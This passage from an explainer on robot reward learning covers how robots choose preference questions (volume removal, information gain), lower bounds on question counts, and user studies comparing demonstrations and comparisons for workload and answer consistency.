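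A "yes" is hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so the paper treats approval as a choice between the path the robot took and the path the person expected. Suppose the robot takes path A and the partner approves. If the partner expected path B, the robot should become 88% sure that they care about speed. If they expected path C, it should become only 73% sure. The robot can't observe what they expected, and their expectations may change as they get used to it.

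A "no" is harder to use because it applies to the whole path, when perhaps only one corner was bad. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, suggest that the robot do the task in short pieces and ask after each one. This makes the bad part easier to find but requires more questions.

The table compares these questions for the two kinds of partner, with β = 1 throughout and δ = 1 for the "about equal" option.

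| Question | Possible answers | Limit (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A or B better? | 2 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Which is best of A, B and C? | 3 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| How do A, B and C rank? | 6 | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| Is A better, is B better, or are they about equal? | 3 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| Is A all right? (The partner expected C) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The robot has only one bit to learn here because it is deciding between two kinds of partner. Larger questions could be more useful if there were more kinds to tell apart. Even so, the limits alone are a poor guide to which question is worth asking.

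### Asking for the reason

When a partner picks one path over another, the robot doesn't know why. Take two new paths that differ in speed and in distance from the sofa. Path D scores 2 for speed and passes one metre from the sofa, and path E scores 0 and passes two metres away. The partner picks D. If they are perfectly consistent, the robot can conclude that

2 × w_speed − w_sofa > 0

This fits a partner who likes speed, but also one who doesn't care about speed and likes the robot to stay close to the sofa.

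Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for a reason as well as a choice, and then draw a conclusion from what they leave out. If the partner says "D, because it's faster", the robot infers that the sofa had nothing to do with it. They would then have made the same choice with the two distances swapped, so the robot adds an imaginary comparison in which D passes two metres from the sofa and E passes one metre away. The partner's supposed preference for D in that comparison gives

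2 × w_speed + w_sofa > 0

Both conditions can hold only if the weight on speed is positive and the weight on distance, whether positive or negative, is smaller in magnitude than twice the weight on speed. The robot has therefore ruled out the possibility that its partner cares only about the sofa, without needing to show another clip.

The number of imaginary comparisons grows quickly, from one with a single unmentioned feature to as many as 31 with five. Peng and colleagues also asked the partner directly which path was better on each feature, for example whether they preferred the speed of D or of E. They trained the reward model on both kinds of answer and found that weighting them equally worked best.

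They tested this on a mushroom-picking game where the mushrooms varied in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. In simulation, their method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task where real people had described what they wanted and a language model (GPT-4) picked out the features from their descriptions.

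Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online to answer questions about mushrooms. Twelve only made comparisons, twelve made comparisons and answered a question about every feature, and twelve did both and also described in words what mattered. The descriptions led to the most accurate rewards. People who answered a question about every feature took longer than those who only made comparisons, found it harder to describe their preferences and were more frustrated. Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures.

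That last result is odd, because these participants answered the same questions as the second group and then did some writing. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters comes more naturally than giving feedback on every feature. But each group had only twelve people, so the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers also gave participants their reward functions, so participants knew exactly which features mattered. People with preferences of their own may find it harder to say which features matter to them.

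The method assumes that a partner doesn't care about features they leave unmentioned. But as with the coffee cup and the laptop, a partner who says "because it's faster" may also care a great deal about the sofa and not have thought of it. Peng and colleagues limit the resulting error by swapping only the values in the two options the person saw. This assumes that the feature didn't matter in that comparison, not that it never matters.

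Some preferences also don't divide into separate features. Shankar and colleagues describe someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but who strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. If the robot asks this person about speed and noise separately, it will choose to be both fast and silent, the combination they dislike.

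The robot can also name a feature before the partner answers. In Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on those when comparing two paths. When it interprets the answer, it sets the rationality coefficient to zero for all the other features. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. The danger is that the partner may not be able to ignore the other features. If the robot asks about distance from a laptop and the partner rejects a path because the coffee would spill, the robot will attribute the whole answer to the distance.

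### Asking the partner to choose from everything

When the robot has only a few options, such as three speeds and three distances, it can list them and ask which ones the partner wants instead of asking carefully designed questions.

Shankar and colleagues tried this with the ten adults with paralysis, who chose the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them for each of seven parts of a meal-preparation task. This took just over four minutes on average. The same people also had up to half an hour to compare complete settings in pairs, with the order varying between participants. They completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, whereas a single pick from a list of eighteen can give up to 4.2 bits of information.

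This way of using comparisons required the most questions, because a robot with a reward function doesn't have to ask about every pair. Shankar and colleagues believe even well-chosen comparisons would be too many for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test this. They also compared the methods by effort, not by how accurately each one captured what people wanted.

A list has its own weaknesses. People disagree about what "medium speed" means, and they may not know what they want until they have seen it. The robot learns which setting the partner likes best, but not how much they would give up to have it. That becomes a problem in a narrow hallway, where the preferred speed and the preferred distance aren't both possible. A list also can't include every path an arm could take to the kitchen.

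In a third method, participants watched the robot do the task and then commented on it freely, by speaking or typing. This took about two minutes longer than the list, but they found it less mentally and physically demanding. Their replies ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model then inferred the settings these replies implied, which shifted much of the work from the person to the software.

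### What people ask, and what they like being asked

Cakmak and Thomaz ran an early comparison of question types, starting with the questions people themselves ask when learning a task. They showed twelve people two videos of each of four tasks, such as an abstract version of making a sandwich out of coloured discs, and let them ask questions before trying the task. Each person asked an average of about 41 questions. Of these, 82% were about features of the task, such as whether the top layer had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for another demonstration. Most questions needed only a yes or a no, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

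In a second experiment, eighteen people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a fizzy drink. They demonstrated each skill twice by guiding its arm, and then Simon asked two questions. With the cereal, it poured and asked whether that was all right. With the salt, it moved its hand to a new starting point and asked for a demonstration from there. With the drink, it asked about a feature, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

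| Kind of question | Time to ask (seconds) | Time to answer (seconds) | Voted smartest | Voted easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was that right? | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Can you show me from here? | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Does this feature matter? | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

People clearly voted feature questions the smartest. The votes on ease did not differ significantly, and people did not agree at all on which questions were the most informative. Feature questions were the easiest to misunderstand. Several people needed the experimenter to repeat one, and excluding those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

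The answers show that a yes-or-no format can lose information. One participant said "yes" to a way of pouring cereal and explained only later, on the questionnaire, that it would work just for a full box. But Simon also tried a valid pour that nobody had demonstrated, probably because it was hard to move the arm that way. A robot that tries a behaviour and asks about it can discover good behaviours that its partner would never have managed to demonstrate.

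The experiment can't show which kind of question is best. Each kind was always paired with the same skill, so a dislike of salting salads would have looked like a dislike of being asked for demonstrations. The researchers wrote the questions in advance and Simon didn't learn from the answers, so nobody could measure how much each question helped it learn. The experiment also didn't include pairwise comparisons. The later studies measured what a robot or a reward model learned, but each compared only two or three kinds of question.

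### Every answer as a choice

All these answers fit the noisy-choice formula, and so do demonstrations and corrections. Jeon and colleagues call this reward-rational choice. Besides the set of options, the robot needs a grounding, their term for a rule that turns each option into a trajectory whose reward the robot can calculate.

In a pairwise comparison, the options are already trajectories, so the robot doesn't have to work out what the options were or which trajectory each one stands for. With a correction, it has to do both. Suppose the robot is carrying the cup to the sink, low over the carpet, and the partner pushes its arm up. The options are all the pushes the partner could have given at that moment. Jeon and colleagues turn each push into a trajectory by bending the planned path smoothly through the new position while keeping its two ends fixed. The robot therefore learns which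 bent path the partner prefers, but nothing about the destination, because all the bent paths end at the same sink.

The off switch also gives the robot a comparison. The partner can press it or leave it alone, so they choose between a path that stops halfway and the path the robot was about to complete. If they press it, the robot should infer that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still. The partner's words are also a choice, made from all the things they could have said. A robot told to keep away from the sofa could obey by never moving, but it can infer that the partner doesn't want this, because they would have told it to stay put if they did.

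The shared formula lets the robot combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, but it also makes those kinds of evidence look more alike than they are. Each kind of answer has its own β, since a person may compare clips more reliably than they steer an arm. If the robot assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.5, the answer "A" will make it 88% sure when it should be only 73% sure.

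Measuring β is difficult when nobody knows the partner's true reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) avoided this problem by assigning people rewards in a game where they earned points according to the colour of the tiles they stood on. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, so the researchers could check both against the right answer. This much feedback would be a lot to ask of somebody who only wants help with the plates. A β measured in a quiet session with no time limit may also be too high for a busy kitchen.

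The formula also leaves out effort. It models the partner as picking whichever option leads to the best behaviour from the robot, but a real partner may pick whichever is quickest. This matters most when partners can choose how to respond. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the choice between, say, a correction and the off switch is itself evidence, because a person who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm must have thought the plan was very bad. A partner who ignores the robot's question and takes the cup out of its gripper has also made such a choice, but they may have done so because they hated both paths or because they were going to the kitchen anyway.

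## Which question should the robot ask next, and how many will it need?

A robot with 1,000 recorded ways of carrying a cup could ask its partner to compare 499,500 pairs. It would learn almost nothing from most of them, and the partner will probably answer a few dozen questions at most. So before each question, the robot scores many candidates and asks the highest-scoring one.

To score the candidate questions, the robot first draws M sets of weights from its belief, each representing a partner it might have. For each question Q and sampled partner w, the noisy-choice formula gives P(q | Q, w), the probability that this partner would answer q. The two best-known scores combine these probabilities differently.

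### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had the robot choose questions by volume removal. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each possible partner by the likelihood that such a partner would give that answer. These likelihoods are below one, so the probabilities add up to less than before until the robot rescales them. The drop in the total is the volume removed, and the robot asks the question that should remove the most on average.

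Let p_q be the average probability of answer q across the sample. The answer removes a volume of 1 − p_q, and the robot expects to hear it with probability p_q, so

expected volume removed = Σ_q p_q (1 − p_q) = 1 − Σ_q p_q²

To make this as large as possible, the robot looks for the question with the smallest value of

Σ_q ( Σ_w P(q | Q, w) )²

With two options, volume removal gives a question the highest score when the robot assigns each answer a probability of 50%. This steers the robot away from questions whose answers it already knows. But the score doesn't distinguish between answers the robot can't predict because it doesn't know what its partner wants and answers it can't predict because its partner has no reason to pick either option.

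In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that this has an absurd consequence. Under volume removal, no question beats showing the partner the same path twice. The proof is short:

1. A question with K options has K answer probabilities, which add up to one. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to 1/K, and it is then 1/K. So no question can remove more than 1 − 1/K.
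2. If all K options are identical, every possible partner picks each one with probability 1/K. This question therefore removes exactly 1 − 1/K, the most that any question can.
3. Bayes' rule has now multiplied the probability of every possible partner by the same number. Rescaling cancels this out, and the robot's belief is what it was before.

The table shows this with β = 1 for the two partners from the earlier example, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about keeping the cup level. Path A is the dash and path B is the slow, level carry.

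| Question | Robot's belief | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| A or A? | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or B? | 88/12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| A or A? | 88/12 | 0.50 | 0 |

At first the two questions have the same score. After one answer, the robot can partly predict how its partner would choose between A and B, so the useless question scores higher.

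Robots that used volume removal still learned. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the score has many local peaks, and that search algorithms tend to stop at one of these before they find the useless question with the highest score. An "about equal" button also helps a little, because identical paths then make one answer more likely than the others. With δ at 1 and the robot at 50/50, the choice between A and B scores 0.648, compared with 0.642 for A and A.

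### Information gain and easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues score questions by information gain instead. Their sampled formula is

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂ [ M · P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ]

The fraction is one partner's probability of giving an answer divided by the average probability across the sample. In the choice between A and B, the partner who cares about speed picks A 88% of the time and the average is 50%, so the fraction is 1.76 and its logarithm is 0.82. For answer B, the logarithm is −2.07. Weighting the logarithms by 88% and 12% and adding them gives 0.47 bits. The result for the other partner is the same, so the average is also 0.47 bits. If the two paths are identical, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the question comes last instead of first.

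Unlike volume removal, information gain subtracts the partner's own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. If both options are the same behaviour (A or A), the partner can only guess, so the subtraction cancels the robot's one bit of uncertainty and the question scores zero. A question scores well only if the robot can't predict the answer and the partner can give it with confidence. The robot therefore favours easy questions without a separate measure of ease.

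Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. This question splits the range in half, but nobody could answer it reliably. Suppose the partner's reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from their ideal speed. With β at 1, they would pick the better of those two speeds only about 55% of the time, and the robot would gain 0.007 bits. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 instead would gain it 0.74 bits, yet volume removal gives both questions the same score.

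All this relies on the robot having a good model of its partner's mistakes. If it assumed that β was 20, it would expect 0.87 bits of information from comparing 4.9 with 5.1, but a partner whose β was actually 1 would be close to guessing. Bıyık and colleagues name this reliance as the main limitation of their method.

The robot also looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues show that if the robot chooses from a fixed set of questions and sampling errors are negligible, it will learn at least 95% as much as it would from the best possible sequence, after asking about three times as many questions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual shortfall may be much smaller.

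### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They simulated 100 partners with random weights and let the robot choose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" button. It also received fewer wrong answers, especially early on, when a wrong answer can misdirect its search.

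They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method. After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

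At the end of each simulation, participants watched one trajectory based on each set of learned weights, and they significantly preferred the one whose weights were learned with information gain. The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. The evidence that easier questions lead to behaviour people like better therefore comes from simulated cars and baskets. Participants had also ranked the features by importance beforehand to encourage consistent answers, which someone clearing a table won't have done.

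Even with a good score, the robot can only choose the best of the available pairs. If every route is both fast and smooth, no pair will show whether the partner is hurried or careful. *CRED* addresses this by designing the environment as well as choosing the trajectories. For a delivery robot, this means setting the comparison on terrain where the routes differ in ways that matter. This is similar to the blocked doorway example, but the partner only has to watch a simulation, so nothing gets in their way.

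### A lower bound on the number of questions

An answer to a pairwise query is worth at most one bit, and this puts a floor under the number of questions. Suppose the partner has d weights, each somewhere between 0 and 1, and the robot wants to place each one in a band of width ε. There are 1/ε bands for each weight, so there are (1/ε)^d possible combinations. After n questions the robot has heard one of 2^n possible sequences of answers, and each sequence can point to only one combination. To cover them all, it needs

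2^n ≥ (1/ε)^d, or n ≥ d × log₂(1/ε)

With bands of 0.1, that means at least 14 questions for four weights and at least 34 for ten. Narrowing the bands adds fewer questions than adding features does. With four weights, going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum only to 27.

Real partners make mistakes, so the robot needs more questions. If a partner went against their own preference 12% of the time, each answer would provide at most 0.47 bits, and the first minimum would rise from 14 to about 28. When two paths are nearly tied, the information in an answer shrinks with the square of the difference between their rewards. A robot that already knows the weights roughly will therefore need about four times as many questions in total to halve its error, and the logarithmic formula will greatly underestimate that number.

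However, the robot may not need precise weights. To choose between the quick carry and the careful carry, it only has to determine whether the weight on speed is above 0.58. In a dish-stacking task with two unknown preferences, a robot typically learned enough to do the job well after two to four questions. The bound roughly indicates how the number of questions grows with the number of features, but it doesn't reliably predict when a particular partner will be satisfied.

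### Rewards without hand-chosen features

In the examples so far, somebody has told the robot which features to measure. A neural network can learn a reward directly from recorded behaviour, so nobody has to think of features such as "distance from the sofa" in advance, but it has many more weights to learn. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained such networks on people's comparisons of short clips, and needed hundreds to thousands of comparisons. A thousand would take almost two hours at the seven-second average from one of the studies above, and about twelve hours at the 44-second average for the adults with paralysis.

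Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, got by with 68. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and there are 4,096 weights between those two layers alone. The bound would call for more than 13,000 answers to place each of those in a band of 0.1. But many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same reward, so the robot doesn't have to find a particular one. Their method works like this:

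1. The robot trains the network on eight answered comparisons and records how the weights change along the way.
2. It finds the 200 directions in which they changed most, and from then on it treats the network as having only 200 adjustable numbers.
3. It keeps a belief over those numbers in the form of a bell curve, and draws 100 complete networks from it.
4. It uses these networks as the sample in the information-gain formula and asks the best question.
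5. It updates the bell curve with the new answer, without retraining on the old ones, and returns to step 3.

The robot asked 60 questions in this way on each of twelve simulated tasks, which included walking, twirling a pen and getting through mazes. The method learned significantly faster than three of the four alternatives. It performed about as well as the fourth and ran more than 40 times faster. Simulated robots trained on the learned rewards did as well as, or slightly worse than, robots trained on the true reward.

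Careful choice of questions explains little of this improvement. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the chosen questions with random ones, their method did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Choosing questions helped a great deal with a more common method, in which the robot trains five separate networks and looks at where they disagree. The new method's improvement seems to come mainly from keeping a better belief, which leaves less for well-chosen questions to add.

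The answers were also simulated, with about 5% to 15% of them wrong. When Zhou and Biyik used real answers from a crowd, none of the methods predicted them well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that people in the crowd wanted different things, which a single bell curve can't represent. A robot with one partner would avoid that problem, but this experiment doesn't show that 68 answers from a real partner would be enough.

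### Starting from what the partner says

A robot can also ask fewer questions if it starts with a better belief about the person's objective. Demonstrations can supply that belief, and Merker and colleagues correct it for neglected features before they choose any questions. In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) get the starting belief from a sentence or two of ordinary language.

Their main example is a route planner with ten features, such as safety, scenery and charging stations. The person might say that they are taking the family for a weekend drive and aren't in a hurry. A language model turns this into several guesses at the feature weights, and the robot gives more probability to weights close to those guesses. It then updates its belief from pairwise queries as usual. In simulation, this helped most when the robot had few answers to learn from. In a household task with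 five comparisons, predictions of the person's choices were 92% accurate with a small language model's guesses and 82% accurate without them. The person's description mostly determined the robot's estimate of how much each feature mattered relative to the others, and further comparisons hardly changed it.

A language model can also misinterpret a person's instructions. Mahmud and colleagues tested five models, and one inferred badly wrong weights from some of the instructions. In the household task, the resulting behaviour was worse than behaviour learned from comparisons alone.

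Mahmud and colleagues also use a language model to filter the questions. The robot ranks them by a measure of uncertainty and asks the first one that the language model judges the person could answer. In the route planner, this raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. But a question picked at random was answerable about 64% of the time, so ranking by uncertainty had lowered the share and the filter only partly restored it.

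The ranking formula may explain why. It averages the chance that each possible partner would pick the option they like less. That average is 12% for the choice between A and B but 50% for two identical paths, so the robot favours questions its partner will struggle to answer. Information gain, by contrast, subtracts this kind of uncertainty. The filter still led to the most accurate predictions in the route planner. In the household task, only about one in five top-ranked questions was answerable, and the filter produced two or three extra answers over 30 questions.

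No people took part. The simulated person couldn't answer when two routes were too similar on the features that mattered most to them, a reasonable but simplified rule. The best language model correctly classified 72% of answerable questions and 62% of unanswerable ones. That model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

### Questions that look arbitrary

Information gain accounts for whether the partner can answer a question, but not for what they will think when they see it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, argue that people find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. In their example, a robot putting away dishes has learned where to stack them but is still unsure how high to carry them. To get the clearest answer about height, it shows one path that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and never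 stacks them. The person, who has already answered several questions about stacking, concludes that the robot hasn't learned from those answers.

An informative question may need an example of bad behaviour, such as carrying a cup at an angle over a laptop. Merker and colleagues showed their questions in simulation because it isn't safe to let a real arm carry out arbitrary trajectories. A safety filter would have limited the robot to acceptable behaviour, leaving less to compare.

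Habibian and colleagues' answer is to have the robot predict what its partner will infer from a question. They describe what the robot has learned by a list of numbers, z*, which holds the average and the spread of each feature across the behaviours it currently thinks might be best. A small spread means that the robot is confident about that feature. They assume that people expect a question to match what the robot has learned:

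P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features in the paths shown. Suppose the robot is sure that the stacking distance should be 0, and thinks the height should be 0.5, give or take 0.3. A question with two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these beliefs exactly and scores 1. If the higher path also misses the stack by 1, the score falls to 0.61, because the question now makes the robot seem unsure about stacking.

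A robot that cared only about this score would learn slowly. It might show two paths that both stack the dishes and both wander up and down, with the same average height. That would reveal what it was unsure about, but the answer would tell it nothing. So Habibian and colleagues add the two aims together:

information gain + λ × (probability the partner gives to z*)

The robot asks the question with the highest total score, where λ sets the weight given to revealing what the robot has learned. As the robot learns more, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually shift towards showing the human what it knows.

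In simulations with 100 partners, the robot learned roughly as fast with the combined method as with information gain alone. The simulated partners learned no more about the robot's progress from purely informative questions than from random ones. This second result depends on the assumed model of how people interpret questions, since the same model chose the questions and simulated the partner. An online survey gives the model some support. After watching questions chosen purely to reveal the robot's progress, 50 people correctly inferred which preferences the robot was unsure about.

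Habibian and colleagues then ran two studies with a Fetch robot and ten people in each. In the first, people answered eight questions per task. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing, and saw no significant difference in what the robot finally learned. In the second, they could stop and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four. With purely informative questions, people never became confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve, whereas with the combined method they stopped after about six.

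Saving six questions out of twelve is more than most improvements in information gain could achieve, and a busy partner would notice it. But the samples were small, and ten people are too few to establish that the two methods learn equally well. Some participants were also unsure how to answer when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose based on whichever feature mattered more, but participants didn't always interpret the question that way.

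### Options that get better as the robot learns

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, found a related problem with information gain that gets worse as the robot's estimate gets closer to the truth. The robot has to show paths that tie under its current estimate of the weights to be unsure of the answer, but the paths also have to differ a lot for the choice to be easy. Suppose the features can take any values inside a ball of radius 1, so that the best possible path scores 1. Two tied paths that each score r can be at most 2√(1 − r²) apart, which is 0.87 when both score 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 2 only when both score 0.

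So a robot with a nearly exact estimate of what its partner wants will keep showing mediocre options, and the partner will see no sign that the estimate is improving.

Dennler and colleagues combine information gain with an older search method, CMA-ES. CMA-ES generates random paths around a current best guess, asks the person to rank them, and moves the guess towards the ones they liked. The options improve but become hard to tell apart. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, generates many paths in the same way, sorts them into a few groups, and shows the person the path at the centre of each group, so the options are fairly good but still visibly different.

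They tested this on 100 simulated people, each of whom ranked four paths in each of 30 rounds. The table gives the average agreement between the learned and true weights over those rounds, where 1 is perfect.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Information gain is more accurate than the new method when there are few features, but less accurate when there are many. It also slows down as features are added. Choosing a question took 0.4 seconds with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32, which is a long wait for someone working beside the robot. The new method took about 5 milliseconds. On average, it also showed people better options at every number of features tested.

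Dennler and colleagues report that, on four simulated robot tasks with four features each, the new method was never more than 0.03 less accurate than information gain. Their own averages show a larger gap on one task, choosing a robot's voice, where agreement was 0.80 with the new method and 0.85 with information gain.

They also had 14 students teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated how well the robot adapted to them at 5.2 with the new method and 4.5 with information gain, a significant difference. The two methods did not differ significantly in ease of use. When the students ranked three methods, with 2 points for first place and 0 for last, the new method averaged 1.48 and information gain came last with 0.63.

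The handovers used four features and the gestures six, a range in which information gain had been more accurate in simulation. The students may therefore have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. Nobody can check this, because the students' true weights were unknown and the study measured only their opinions.

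## Are comparisons easier for people than demonstrations, and are the answers accurate?

Roboticists often recommend comparisons because they are supposed to be easy for people. Pressing a button should take a busy partner less effort than guiding a robot's arm to the sink. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested this assumption in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Twelve people answered preference queries about a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The researchers compared their NASA-TLX workload scores, which run from 0 to 100, with those of twelve people from the earlier study who had guided a real arm by hand. In both groups, the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Here, p is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equal.

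| | Comparing | Demonstrating by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, leaving out physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparing clearly takes less physical effort. Physical demand, one of the six ratings in the overall score, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two methods. The other five ratings, which include mental demand and frustration, differ little on average. The study therefore gives no evidence that comparing is less tiring mentally, but it doesn't prove that the two methods are equally tiring either. With groups this small, the true gap in those five ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favour of demonstrating to 15 in favour of comparing.

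The workload score of 17.4 also depends on the explanation. When the same people answered queries without one, their overall workload was about 25, slightly above the figure for demonstrations. Adding an explanation therefore lowered workload by about as much as replacing demonstrations with explained queries. The conditions were also good for comparing, because people saw two simulated clips side by side, could replay them as often as they liked, and didn't have to carry plates at the same time.

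### People who tried both

The two groups in that comparison were different people, who may use the rating scale differently. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, avoided this problem by having everyone try every method. Their 144 participants taught by demonstrating, comparing two options, giving one option a thumbs up or down, and marking the best part of one option. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to touch down upright between two flags, and half taught a program to caption photographs. Each person answered five questions of each kind, and had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slow reactions suggest that the main task is taking up someone's attention.

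In the lander task, people took significantly longer to compare two videos than to fly the lander with four keys, and they were less confident in their answers. The two methods did not differ significantly in people's ratings of their own mental effort or in their reactions to the circle. When people ranked all four methods, demonstrating came first and comparing second.

The order changed with the photographs, where a demonstration meant typing a one-word caption. People liked the thumbs best, then comparing, then typing, although they were most confident in the captions they had typed. The order may have changed partly because people can read two captions in a second but have to wait for two videos to play through.

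Koppol and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the idea that comparing is friendlier than demonstrating. They measured how confident people were, but not how much a robot could have learned from the answers. Their participants also steered a lander with four keys, which is far easier than steering a robot arm.

Their results also give a reason not to rely on a single measure of mental effort. People rated marking the relevant part of a photograph as the hardest of the four methods, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. The researchers suggest that people took longer over this task and so had more chances to notice the circle.

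### Waiting for questions, and switching between them

People don't necessarily find queries easier than demonstrations, even when a robot arm is awkward to steer. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), participants steered a robot arm from a keyboard. They trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 preference queries. Bıyık and colleagues report that participants had trouble with the controls but did not rate the method with queries as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait, since the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or more than 11 minutes in total. One person also found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked.

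A faster computer would shorten the wait, but the order of the questions can also make them harder to answer. A robot that always asks the most informative question might ask about cups, then napkins, then cups again, so the partner has to switch context each time. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that questions chosen only for efficiency can slow people down or lead them to make more errors, which cancels some of the benefit of asking fewer questions.

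They tested this with 26 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. One version of the robot asked about whatever it was most uncertain of. Another tried to minimise the person's workload by considering how each question followed from the last, and a third combined the two aims. The combined version was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they had done. In his dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), Racca reports that the choice of strategy affected error rates, response times and workload. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of effort, since ten questions about cups may be less of a nuisance than six about unrelated things in the kitchen.

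### Do people give the same answer twice?

If an answer reflects a stable preference, the person should give it again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier between pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions. Without seeing their first answers, they preferred the same reply again in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one reply "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

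These rates understate how reliable each answer is, because a slip on either day is enough to make the two disagree. Suppose people's preferences stayed the same, and each answer had an independent 80% chance of matching them. The two answers would then agree

0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time

The same calculation gives 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones. An answer that is right 80% of the time gives at most 0.28 bits of information. The partner in the earlier example, who chose correctly between the dash and the level carry 88% of the time, gave the robot 0.47 bits.

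The sample is small, and chance could explain the difference between strong and slight preferences. Some people may also have changed their minds in three days. The participants judged text, so a person comparing two ways of carrying a cup could be more consistent or less.

People seem to be even less consistent when they score behaviour as it happens. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored a computer player in real time across three games. The researchers compared near-identical stretches of play from different moments and found that the scores often differed widely. They chose these examples to show the problem, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the pattern fits Jeon and colleagues' suggestion that people score behaviour against what they expected, since expectations shift during a game. A comparison at least shows the person both options together.

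People can answer consistently and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake twice. To measure accuracy, researchers usually assign people a reward and count the answers that match it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, seven people compared paths across coloured tiles and came close to the best possible performance on this measure.

An answer that doesn't match the score is not always a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of animations, each with its score displayed above it for use when they couldn't decide. In ambiguous cases, most of them still preferred the animation with the lower score, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These answers would count as errors if the scores were assumed to be correct, but they are useful information for a robot learning how people like things done.

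### Near ties, long clips and several features

People probably make more errors when the options are nearly equal, judging by their less repeatable "slightly better" answers. But they may recognise when they can't tell which option is better. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) let the person comparing a four-legged robot's gaits mark a pair as too close to call. Their system learns from these marks which pairs to avoid. It needed fewer queries than earlier methods, and its advantage was largest when the gaits were hard to judge.

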